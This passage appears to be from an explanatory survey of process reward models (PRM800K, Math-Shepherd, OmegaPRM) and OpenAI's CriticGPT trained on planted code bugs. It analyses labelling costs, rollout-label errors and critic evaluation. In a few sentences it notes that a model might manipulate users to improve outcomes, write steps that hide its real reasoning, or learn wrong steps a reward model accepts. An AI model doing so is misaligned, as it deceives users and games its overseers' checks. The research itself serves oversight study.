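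DeepMind's team trained generators on reward-model scores and found no clear advantage for step labels. For a generator first trained on human solutions, the reasoning error was 3.8% after training with the reward model built on step labels (PRM) and 3.4% with the one built on final answers (ORM). Mathematics is also a weak test of the safety argument for step labels. Uesato and colleagues point out that bad steps usually hurt the outcome in mathematics, whereas in other tasks a model could improve the outcome by manipulating a user. They add that a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, so approving the steps doesn't guarantee that the underlying reasoning is acceptable.

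### Reducing the cost of step labels

The alignment tax measures performance and does not count the labour of labelling. Lightman said in his talk that the labels were so expensive that the team "only got one go" at the full-scale experiment. The team therefore chose carefully which solutions to label instead of picking them at random, an approach known as active learning.

To measure the benefit, Lightman and colleagues ran another small-scale simulation with the large PRM as the labeller. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They then selected solutions for labelling: 80% were the most convincing wrong ones, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. They estimated that this was 2.6 times as efficient as random selection, so 100 solutions chosen this way would be worth about 260 random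 ones.

This figure comes from a simulation that differed slightly from how PRM800K was built. In the simulation, the researchers chose all the solutions with one fixed model, but in the real collection they retrained the PRM after every round. They also tried retraining in the simulation, but it was unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the results were no better. So there is evidence that choosing convincing wrong solutions helps, but no evidence that the repeated retraining did.

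By 2025, many researchers had replaced human labelers with models or with rollout labels, which require a great deal of computation. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used active learning to choose which solutions a model would label. Their PRM had several separate output layers, each estimating the probability that a step was correct. They checked these estimates for each step up to the first one the PRM considered wrong, and selected a solution only if the average estimate for some step was between 5% and 95% or the estimates disagreed by more than a small amount. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, then labeled the selected solutions.

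On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched the result of labelling everything at half the cost. The researchers then applied it to 1,061,763 new solutions and needed labels for only 563,030 (53%) of them. The resulting PRM scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error, slightly higher than two other models of the same size. The researchers estimated that their labelling cost 20% as much as one model's and 6% as much as the other's. A similar model that they trained on the human-labelled PRM800K scored 56.0%, so a good result on this benchmark no longer required human labels.

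The two selection methods target different mistakes. Lightman and colleagues selected solutions that the PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, which requires a reference answer. Duan and colleagues selected solutions for which the PRM's predictions were uncertain, so their method works without reference answers. But it skips solutions in which the PRM rates a wrong step as correct with high confidence, and the earlier method was designed to catch these mistakes. The study measured savings in labeling by a model, QwQ-32B, and didn't test whether they would carry over to human labelers. QwQ-32B scored 81.6% on ProcessBench, so some of its labels were probably wrong.

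## Labels from sampled continuations, 2023 to 2024

QwQ-32B labels a step by reading it and judging whether it is correct. An older automatic method, rollout labelling, ignores the step's content and labels it by how many continuations from that step reach the reference answer. Two teams developed this method independently. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to mathematics. Two months later, *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied it to mathematics and code under the name Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS).

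### Soft and hard labels

Rollout labels can be soft or hard. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Using the hard label means assuming that a model can't get from a wrong step to the right answer. If so, a single success shows that the step is correct, and any failures come from later mistakes.

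Shao and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models. A third model wrote eight rollouts from every step, and they used these to label about 440,000 solutions. They trained their PRM on hard labels for convenience, since it then only has to predict one of two special words after each step. Wang and colleagues used soft labels. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and 32 rollouts per step. With four or five steps in a typical solution, that comes to roughly 4,600 rollouts per problem.

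Wang and colleagues also labelled short Python programs, treating each line as a step and running tests on the finished program instead of comparing answers. The method therefore works wherever software can check the result, even if many results are acceptable.

To check the labels' accuracy, Shao and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts agreed with the human marks 86% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the rollouts, and 85% with a 13-billion-parameter model. Two simpler methods that compare each step with a reference solution reached about 75%. But GSM8K is easy, and the models had trained on the same problems. When the researchers removed those problems from the large model's training data, its labels became clearly worse. They concluded that a model should learn the questions before it writes rollouts for them, which isn't possible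 for problems that nobody has solved yet.

### What the first PRMs trained on these labels could do

LLaMA2-70B generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a correct one for 44.5% of the problems. The figure was 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. With a stronger generator, DeepSeek-67B, the PRM's lead over majority voting shrank from 5.1 points to 1.6.

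The size of the PRM mattered too. When Shao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter PRM to choose among a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions, it did worse than majority voting. Wang and colleagues' PRM also did worse than majority voting on MATH, and they suspected that this was because it was smaller than the generator. These results suggest that a weak model trained on rollout labels may struggle to supervise a stronger one.

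Shao and colleagues also used their PRM to train generators, which Lightman and colleagues had not tried. They rewarded the generator after every step and compared this with giving a single reward from an ORM at the end.

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rewards from the ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewards from the PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

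Step rewards helped more on both sets. The scores count only final answers, so they don't show whether the generator's reasoning also improved or whether it learned to write wrong steps that the PRM accepts. After the training, the PRM no longer chose well among the generator's MATH solutions, scoring 41.1% against 42.3% for majority voting. Shao and colleagues think the generator had become too strong for it.

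### Combining scores that are too low or too high

Shao and colleagues found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on soft and hard labels. Wang and colleagues found that the better choice depends on how the step scores are combined. Soft labels tend to be too low for correct steps, because the model often makes mistakes later in the rollout. This harms any rule that relies on the lowest step score. Hard labels tend to be too high, because a single lucky rollout gives a step a label of 1, and this harms rules that rely on the highest score.

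Wang and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K with three models of 7 billion parameters. Two of them had extra training on mathematics problems.

| Labels | Solution score | Llemma | Llemma, extra training | Mistral, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Highest step | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft | Lowest step | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard | Highest step | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard | Lowest step | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

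The pattern is the same for all three models, and soft labels performed best when each solution was judged by its highest-scoring step. This seems odd, since one good step can't make up for a bad one. Wang and colleagues noticed that their PRM usually gave early steps lower scores, so the highest score tended to come from late in the solution, where less could still go wrong.

Early steps are harder to label because the rollouts must generate more of the answer. On the Python problems, a PRM chose a correct program 54.2% of the time when it used the scores of all lines, and 57.8% when it used only those of the last three. A model trained only on test results did so 56.8% of the time. Because the labels work best near the end of an answer, they are less useful for finding errors near the beginning.

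### Binary search for the first error

Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed OmegaPRM to reduce the compute needed to sample several rollouts from every step. Lightman and colleagues had trained a good PRM on labels that stop at the first error, so OmegaPRM searches for the first error and skips most of the other steps.

Suppose a solution has 16 steps and a wrong final answer. With eight rollouts per step, labelling every step takes 16 × 8 = 128 rollouts. OmegaPRM instead searches for the first error, starting in the middle. If any rollout from the end of step 8 reaches the correct answer, it treats the first eight steps as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It then repeats the test on the remaining half.

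| Rollouts start after | Result | Where the first error must be |
|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | At least one succeeds | Steps 9 to 16 |
| Step 12 | None succeeds | Steps 9 to 12 |
| Step 10 | At least one succeeds | Step 11 or 12 |
| Step 11 | None succeeds | Step 11 |

Four tests of eight rollouts each require 32 rollouts, a quarter of the original number. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the reduction is larger for longer solutions. A 64-step solution would need about six tests instead of 64.

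Earlier methods split solutions into steps at line breaks. OmegaPRM counts any run of consecutive tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as a step, so a step can begin or end in the middle of a sentence. It aims for about 16 steps per solution and stops searching when the remaining section is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. Luo and colleagues had noticed that many steps in Math-Shepherd's data were not coherent units either, and supposed that a PRM doesn't need them to be.

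### A tree of stored rollouts

A single search produces dozens of complete solutions that share their opening steps, and many of them contain their own errors. OmegaPRM stores these solutions in a tree so that it can search them later without generating new ones from scratch.

Each node of the tree, called a state, consists of the question and a partial solution. For each state *s*, the program records N(s), the number of times it has chosen that state, and MC(s), the share of rollouts from it that reached the reference answer. MC stands for Monte Carlo, meaning estimation by random sampling. The program also calculates a value Q(s, r) for each stored rollout *r* from that state. It then repeats three stages, which Luo and colleagues call select, binary search and maintain.

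In the select stage, the program picks a stored rollout to examine. It considers only states from which some rollouts succeeded and others failed. The value of a rollout is

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) × β^(len(r)/L)

where len(r) is its length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500. For a rollout of 300 tokens from a state where three quarters of the rollouts succeed,

Q = 0.5^0.25 × 0.9^0.6 = 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79

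If only a quarter of the rollouts succeed, the first factor falls to 0.5^0.75 = 0.59 and Q to 0.56. The formula therefore gives higher scores to rollouts that start from states from which more rollouts succeed. If such a rollout ends in a wrong answer, it contains a mistake that the generator usually avoids. Luo and colleagues adapted this from the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions of PRM800K, replacing the PRM's score with the rollout success rate. The second factor mildly penalises length, so a 1,000-token rollout from the better state would have a Q of 0.68.

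If the program used Q alone, it would keep returning to the same few states. It therefore adds an exploration term that is larger for states it has seldom chosen:

U(s) = c × √(total visits to all states) ÷ (1 + N(s))

where c is 0.125. The program picks the rollout with the highest Q + U. Suppose it has made 64 visits in all. A state it has never chosen gets U = 0.125 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1.00, and a state it has chosen three times gets 0.25. If the new state has the lower Q from the example, its total is 0.56 + 1.00 = 1.56, which beats 0.79 + 0.25 = 1.04. Once the program has chosen both states equally often, U is the same for both and Q decides.

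The binary search stage then looks for the first error in the chosen rollout and adds the points it tested to the tree as new states. In an example from the OmegaPRM study, the search tests the solution after steps 4, 6 and 7 and finds success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so step 7 contains the first error. The rate rises between steps 4 and 6 because correct steps leave less work to do. With eight rollouts per test, six from step 4 and four from step 6 would fail, giving later searches ten wrong solutions to use.

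In the maintain stage, OmegaPRM adds one to the visit count of the chosen state and calculates MC and Q for the new states and rollouts. Unlike the game-playing systems that made MCTS famous, it does not update the statistics of earlier positions on the path. It stops after 100 searches per question, or earlier if it runs out of rollouts to examine.

### How much more data the search produced

With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues collected 200,000 data points by testing every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, 75 times as many. They don't define a data point, and the algorithm doesn't obviously explain such a large ratio. In the 16-step example, testing every step takes eight rollouts per label. Binary search takes 32 rollouts in all, so even if it labelled all 16 steps, it would take two per label, a fourfold saving. Reusing stored rollouts also avoids generating new solutions,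 but generating a solution takes little computation compared with the dozens of rollouts needed to search it. Binary search clearly saves computation, but the two totals may count different things, so the factor of 75 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

The team trained its PRM on a random tenth of the 15 million labels. It separately compared three training methods by how accurately the PRM classified steps from MATH test problems.

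| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soft label | 70.1% |
| Hard label | 63.3% |
| Pairwise preference | 64.2% |

In pairwise training, the PRM compares two possible next steps from the same partial solution. If their success rates are *p* and *q*, the target probability that the first one is better is (1 + p − q)/2. For rates of 0.75 and 0.25, the target is 0.75.

Soft labels performed best by a clear margin, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' best result. But Luo and colleagues say only that the test set was small, and don't explain who or what decided which of its steps were correct. If they also used rollouts for this, the accuracy measures how well the PRM predicts rollout labels and is weak evidence of how well it finds errors.

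### Two points above majority voting

The main result for OmegaPRM is on MATH500, the same 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues used for testing. Gemini Pro, a Google model, solved 51% of them with a single solution per problem. With OmegaPRM, it reached 69.4% through weighted voting among 64 solutions, using the PRM's scores as weights. Luo and colleagues also report results for other methods with 64 solutions, including PRMs trained on other labels.

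| Method | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 67.2% | 92.7% | 54.7% | 90.6% |
| Math-Shepherd's labels | 67.2% | 92.7% | 57.4% | 90.5% |
| Rollouts from every step, by Gemini Pro | 67.2% | 91.8% | 55.2% | 91.4% |
| PRM800K | 67.6% | 92.9% | 57.2% | 91.7% |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 92.2% |

Majority voting alone raises Gemini Pro's accuracy from 51% to 67.2%, which is about 16 of the 18 points gained. The PRM adds the other 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. For Gemma 2, a smaller open model, the PRM adds 3.5 points on MATH500. OmegaPRM's labels gave the best result in every column, so their advantage is probably real, but it is much smaller than the headline gain of 18 points.

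The table is also weak evidence that rollout labels are better than human ones. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while Gemini Pro wrote the solutions that OmegaPRM labelled. A PRM trained on Gemini Pro's mistakes has an advantage when it chooses among Gemini Pro's solutions. Gemma 2 wrote the solutions in neither dataset, and when the PRMs choose among its solutions, OmegaPRM's lead over PRM800K on MATH500 is one point, or five problems. Shao and colleagues had also beaten PRM800K with their labels, which they attributed partly to the same mismatch and partly to having four times as much data.

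### Correct steps that fail

A correct step gets a hard label of 0 whenever all its rollouts fail, and this happens more often as problems get harder. If the generator succeeds half the time from a correct partial solution, the probability that all eight rollouts fail is 0.5^8, or 0.4%. If it succeeds 25% of the time, the probability is 10%. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the probability is

0.9^8 = 0.43

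so almost half of such steps get the wrong label. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%.

In binary search, one such failure also sends the rest of the search to the wrong steps. In the 16-step example, the search tests two correct partial solutions, after steps 8 and 10. If rollouts from each succeed 10% of the time, and rollouts from wrong steps never succeed, the search finds the real error only if at least one of the eight rollouts succeeds in each test. The probability of that is 0.57 × 0.57, or 32%. If all eight rollouts from step 8 fail, the search moves to steps 1 to 8, which are all correct, and marks one of them as the first error. With a 50% success rate, the search would find the real error 99% of the time.

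Luo and colleagues try to limit this by sampling 32 solutions to each question and dropping the question if all are wrong or all are right. This removes most of the questions that the generator almost never solves. But a question it solves 10% of the time has a 97% chance of staying in, and is hard enough that eight rollouts will mislabel many correct steps. The filter also leaves the PRM with little training on the hardest questions, where people would most want help finding errors.

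More rollouts would reduce this kind of mistake, at a higher cost. They also make the opposite mistake more likely.

### Wrong steps that succeed

A model can recover from a wrong step. In the opening fraction problem, the faulty third step leads to x = 7. A generator that checks this result would get 7/14, which is 1/2 and not 2/5, and might go back and find the correct answer, 14. A rollout can also reach the right answer by guessing or through a second mistake that cancels the first.

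The next table shows how the number of rollouts affects hard labels for a correct step with a 10% success rate and a wrong step from which the model recovers 5% of the time.

| Rollouts | Correct step gets 0 | Wrong step gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 19% |
| 8 | 43% | 34% |
| 16 | 19% | 56% |
| 32 | 3% | 81% |

No number of rollouts makes both false successes and false failures rare. This would explain why Shao and colleagues' hard labels became less accurate when they used more than four rollouts. On easy problems, rollouts from correct steps rarely fail, so extra rollouts mostly add false successes.

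Recovery can also make binary search give the wrong answer, because the method assumes that rollouts can succeed from any point before the first error and from no point after it. If one rollout recovers from the end of step 12 in the example, the search treats the first 12 steps as correct and moves to steps 13 to 16. It then reports an error there and misses the real one in step 11. This is more likely with a generator that often corrects its own mistakes. Improving the generator therefore has mixed effects, since its rollouts fail less often after correct steps but succeed more often after wrong ones.

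Soft labels reduce these errors but do not remove their cause. The soft label of a wrong step with a 5% recovery rate stays near 0.05 however many rollouts are sampled, and Shao and colleagues found that soft labels moved closer to the human marks as the number of rollouts grew. But a correct step on a hard problem may have a success rate of 10%, and a wrong step on an easy problem may have one of 30%. More rollouts only make the estimates of these rates more precise, and the wrong step still gets the higher label. OmegaPRM uses soft labels only for training, and its search still depends on whether any rollout succeeds.

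Neither Luo and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues know how much these mistakes harm a PRM. Random mistakes should partly cancel out over a million labels, but mistakes that depend on a problem's difficulty would not, and could train the PRM to score correct steps too low on hard problems. Benchmarks where people have marked the first error can test this more directly than the share of problems solved.

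### The need for reference answers

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for questions with known answers, and that open-ended tasks would need a different approach. The answers are needed only for training, so the finished PRM can score steps on problems without a known answer. None of these studies tested whether its scoring generalises to problems that people can't check.

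Labelling steps with rollouts requires a reference answer, but a person who can follow the argument can mark a wrong step without one. Rollouts therefore save labour in the fields where supervision is already easiest.

### Later versions

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) used OmegaPRM's approach to label a dataset of MATH solutions, which they released in *OpenR* along with open-source software for training models to reason. They trained a PRM on this dataset, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data, combining human and rollout labels as both Shao's and Luo's teams had recommended.

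OmegaPRM uses eight rollouts on every point it tests, however clear the result. Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, introduced by Ma, Qi and colleagues in *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), uses between 6 and 32. It starts with six rollouts and sorts them into three groups by length and by how confident the model was when it wrote them. It then samples more from whichever group has the most uncertain success rate, and stops when the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32. When picking rollouts to search, it explores widely at first and gradually gives more weight to Q.

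On average, the method used 20.0 rollouts for steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, but only 6.9 for steps below 0.2 and 7.1 for steps above 0.8. This is efficient for estimating success rates but has a drawback for finding errors, because a correct step on a hard problem also has a low success rate. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 53% chance that the first six rollouts all fail, and the low average for such steps suggests that the method seldom runs many more after that. It therefore saves computation on the steps where extra rollouts would help most to distinguish correct steps on hard problems from wrong ones.

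The reported gains are hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues state that they built their training data from problems in GSM8K and MATH500, and MATH500 is also one of their test sets. The other three test sets, one from the American competition AIME and two of olympiad-level problems, are safer evidence. On these, they used best-of-N to compare their PRM with one trained on PRM800K. With GLM-4-9B as the generator, the two PRMs tied on AIME, and theirs was ahead by 1.1 and 0.2 points on the olympiad-level sets. With Qwen3-8B, theirs was ahead by 3.3 and 4.0 points on two of the three sets and behind by 0.3 on the other.

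*MM-PRM* (2025) extends OmegaPRM to mathematics problems that include images, such as geometry diagrams. From 10,000 school problems, the pipeline produced about 747,000 step labels. Using the resulting PRM to choose among 16 solutions to each of 500 similar problems raised accuracy from 33.9% to 42.8%. On harder olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 24.0%. The PRM also raised accuracy for generators nearly ten times as large as the one that produced its training data. The main results compare the PRM only with the generator's unaided accuracy. They don't include majority voting, which accounted for most of Gemini Pro's improvement, so it is unclear how much of the gain required step labels.

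When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, soft labels gave 43.0% accuracy in this study and hard labels gave 34.4%, barely above the generator's unaided accuracy. When the score was the lowest step score, the difference was only 0.6 points, which fits the earlier finding that hard labels suit that rule better. *MM-PRM* attributes the advantage of soft labels to the information they keep about difficulty and uncertainty. Guessing may be another reason. Half of the 10,000 problems are multiple-choice, and if a question has four options, a model that guesses after a wrong step will be right a quarter of the time. With eight rollouts, at least one guess would be right in 90% of cases, and the wrong step would get a hard label of 1.

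## CriticGPT and planted bugs, 2024

Rollout labels require a reference answer, which most requests to an assistant such as ChatGPT don't have. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published another way to get reliable training data. They paid contractors to plant bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and used the results to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Unlike OpenAI's 2022 critic, which was a smaller model, CriticGPT works on real requests from ChatGPT's training data and learned from ratings of its critiques instead of imitating human ones.

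The team chose code partly because bugs in AI-written code were already a practical problem, and partly because people can judge whether a bug is real more objectively than whether a conversation was good. OpenAI also planned to have AI models do much of its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), which would involve a lot of programming. The training uses human ratings rather than test suites because the team wanted a method that would work for long, open-ended tasks that no program can check.

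### Inserting bugs that a critic misses

The researchers selected ChatGPT responses in which at least half of the lines were Python, and treated the largest block of code as the answer. A contractor then added a subtle bug to the answer.

One request was for a function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's code created each list separately. The contractor replaced it with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but creates a single list and refers to it n times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The contractor also explained the bug in writing, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.

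Before submitting a bug, contractors ran a critic model on the altered program three times. If the critic found the bug every time, they were supposed to try a trickier one. Suppose a critic has probability *p* of finding a certain bug in each critique. The probability that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is

1 − p³

A bug that the critic finds half the time has an 88% chance of passing the rule, and one that it finds 90% of the time has a 27% chance. So the rule mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. The researchers didn't enforce it strictly, but noticed that it made the bugs harder to find, both for critics and for themselves.

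OpenAI twice replaced the contractors' critic during the months of data collection. Contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT, and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT. The "convincing wrong-answer" solutions in PRM800K served a similar purpose, but finding them required reference answers.

### Rating four critiques

After planting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own explanation of the bug. The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

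- Does it point out the planted bug? McAleese and colleagues call this measure critique-bug inclusion.
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem, meaning a hallucinated bug?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the other three?

The separate questions help because critiques can be good in different ways. A critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is arguably more useful than one that makes two true but trivial complaints. For the overall rating, contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

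Contractors tended to rate their own explanations higher than other people rated them, though they sometimes found a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own. When evaluating the finished critic, the researchers made sure nobody rated their own critique.

The researchers compared scores only within each group of four critiques, because two people may agree on which critique is better even if one person's 5 means the same as the other's 3. If two critiques got the same score, each received half a win.

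Dividing the total length of the study's texts by their average length gives an estimate of 13,000 answers and 45,000 model-written critiques in the training data. This is small compared with the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K, although rating a critique involves more than labelling a step.

### How a known bug makes ratings more reliable

Someone who rates a critique of ordinary code has to check whether each claim is true and whether the critique missed anything important, which is the same difficult work the critic is meant to help with. A rater who can't do this may prefer the critique that is better written or sounds more confident. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them shows little about which critic is better at finding serious bugs.

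With a planted bug, the rater knows about one serious error in advance and only has to check whether each critique describes it. McAleese and colleagues found that two raters agreed clearly more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on questions such as whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the program was an ordinary low-rated answer. They agreed much more often when the program contained a planted bug and they could read its description.

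To find out how much this mattered for training, the researchers trained critics only on ratings for unmodified code. These critics did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model, which then gave the critic misleading rewards.

This result is less certain than the study's main ones. GPT-4 replaced human raters in the evaluation because the critics performed so badly that the team didn't think human evaluation was worthwhile. Tampered programs also made up most of the training data, so leaving them out may have meant training on much less data as well as on less reliable ratings.

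### From ratings to a trained critic

The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, much like ChatGPT's. The reward model learned from the contractors' overall rankings, and the researchers trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change a model. The critic and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a partly trained model, so comparing them would mainly show the effect of training on critiques.

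Unlike imitation, this training can teach a critic to write better critiques than its raters would have written. A contractor who overlooked a second bug in a program can still give a high rating to a critique that points it out.

The training made critics of several sizes better at finding planted bugs. The team estimated that matching this improvement through pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, would take about 30 times as much computation. This estimate is a projection from the trend across model sizes, so it is only rough.

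Reinforcement learning also made the critic more cautious. CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive, partly because ChatGPT had received much more training overall. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT that the researchers trained with a similar amount of data and computation.

### Searching for a longer critique

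To get more comprehensive critiques without retraining the critic, the team developed Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). A beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most promising. In CriticGPT's output, each comment follows a passage that it quotes from the program, which the study calls a highlight. The search works as follows:

1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the critic to quote part of the program and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
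2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the marker that ends each of these two critiques, and their last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Add a new opening marker and sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two again, and continue until there have been four rounds of sampling.
5. Choose one critique from all the rounds, using the formula below.

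The first round produces four critiques and each later round produces eight, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. Critiques from early rounds remain available in the last step, so a short one can still win. The search chooses the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Without the forced markers, the critic might stop after one or two comments. Forcing it to continue can reveal another real bug, but it also makes the critic comment on something even if nothing else is wrong. The reward model should give a lower score to a critique padded with weak or false comments. The length modifier sets how large a drop in score the search will accept for another comment.

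Suppose the search has found three critiques with the reward scores shown below. The last three columns give their totals for different length modifiers.

| Highlights | Reward score | Modifier 0.1 | Modifier 0.2 | Modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

With a modifier of 0.1, the search returns two comments, which are likely to be sound but may miss a bug. With 0.4, it returns six, but the low reward score suggests that some are nitpicks or hallucinated bugs. The researchers tried four settings, which produced CriticGPT critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. On natural bugs, longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. Unless stated otherwise, CriticGPT's results come from the setting that averages four highlights.

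The team also applied the search and the reward model to ChatGPT. This improved its critiques, but they averaged between four and seven highlights. The search produced short, precise critiques only with CriticGPT, so training the critic had benefits that search alone did not provide.

### Comparing critics with human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of programs. One contained planted bugs kept out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs, in answers where an earlier rater had given a low score and described a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

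The human reviewers were contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, and did so 4% of the time.

Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT found many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques of those bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. The difference was smaller for naturally occurring bugs.

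| Comparison on natural bugs | First preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT and an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Studies more often report 95% intervals, which would be about twice as wide, but even those would stay above 50% for all three comparisons.

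After reading the human reviews, the researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. They also noticed that contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and that some planted bugs were very hard to find. They were confident that some people could outperform the models. So the result applies to the reviewers OpenAI was using at the time, and better reviewers might reverse it.

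Contractors designed the planted bugs to be difficult for models, yet models still found more of them than people did. A person had already found every bug in the set of natural bugs, which should favour human reviewers, but raters still preferred CriticGPT. However, that set excludes the natural bugs that the first rater missed, so the comparison can't show how well CriticGPT finds the bugs people most need help with.

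The preference figures are also a less direct measure than critique-bug inclusion, because people often disagree about the overall quality of critiques. Models' critiques contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than human critiques, but raters still preferred them. CriticGPT's comments on the "/safedir" program, for example, included a correct warning about similarly named directories, but also complaints that the program opened files only for reading and that its error message might reveal sensitive details. The researchers use this critique as an example of CriticGPT overstating how serious an issue is.

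OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that raters preferred the assisted critique in 60.4% of comparisons, compared with about 50% if assistance made no difference. The figure doesn't measure how much they preferred it, but some press reports misread it as the size of the improvement. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 human reviewers aided by CriticGPT outperform non-AI counterparts* reported a 60% improvement in trainers' performance. heise online's *CriticGPT* reported that people who use both models for coding perform 60 percent better than those who use only ChatGPT, although the participants were reviewing code, not writing it.

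### How people reduce a critic's false claims

Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT started with its comments already filled in. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, less often edited its wording, and seldom added comments of their own.

A person working with CriticGPT produced fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone because the person mostly acted as a filter. Suppose the critic makes four comments: two describe real bugs, one is a nitpick and one is false. If the reviewer deletes the false comment, the critique still identifies both bugs, and its precision rises from 2/4 to 2/3. Reviewers can often confirm a described bug even if they would have missed it themselves.

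Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT still let through more false claims than people made on their own. OpenAI acknowledges that hallucinated bugs sometimes led trainers to make labeling mistakes. Reviewers can also delete a correct comment that they don't understand. They seldom added comments about other bugs, so their critiques were, unsurprisingly, no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, though substantially more comprehensive than those of unassisted people.

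At the same level of comprehensiveness, reviewers assisted by CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did alone, whatever its search settings. Increasing the length modifier only trades precision for recall, whereas a person adds knowledge about which claims are true. This is the study's best evidence for keeping a person involved, because raters' overall preferences don't show that people added anything. Raters preferred assisted reviews to unassisted human reviews slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unassisted human reviews, though the difference is within the margin of error.

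### A second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT was also useful for checking ratings that people had already given. A version that did not use the search reviewed many answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most were not code, although CriticGPT had trained only on critiques of code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view.

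In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had considered flawless.

The fourfold difference overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic reported a problem in a share *f* of all the answers, the share of answers with a confirmed serious problem would be

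0.24 × f

This is 12% if the critic flagged half of the answers and 6% if it flagged a quarter. So the critic found more serious problems than an unaided second rater only if it flagged more than a quarter. A critique might also persuade a contractor to lower a rating without good reason, and this experiment had no planted errors to check against.

CriticGPT found hundreds of problems that the first raters had missed, and it can help decide which answers to recheck. When contractors started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, they were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones. The result is also some evidence that training on planted bugs in code can help with other tasks, but it is limited because about three quarters of the flagged answers turned out not to have a serious problem.

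### No significant help on competition code

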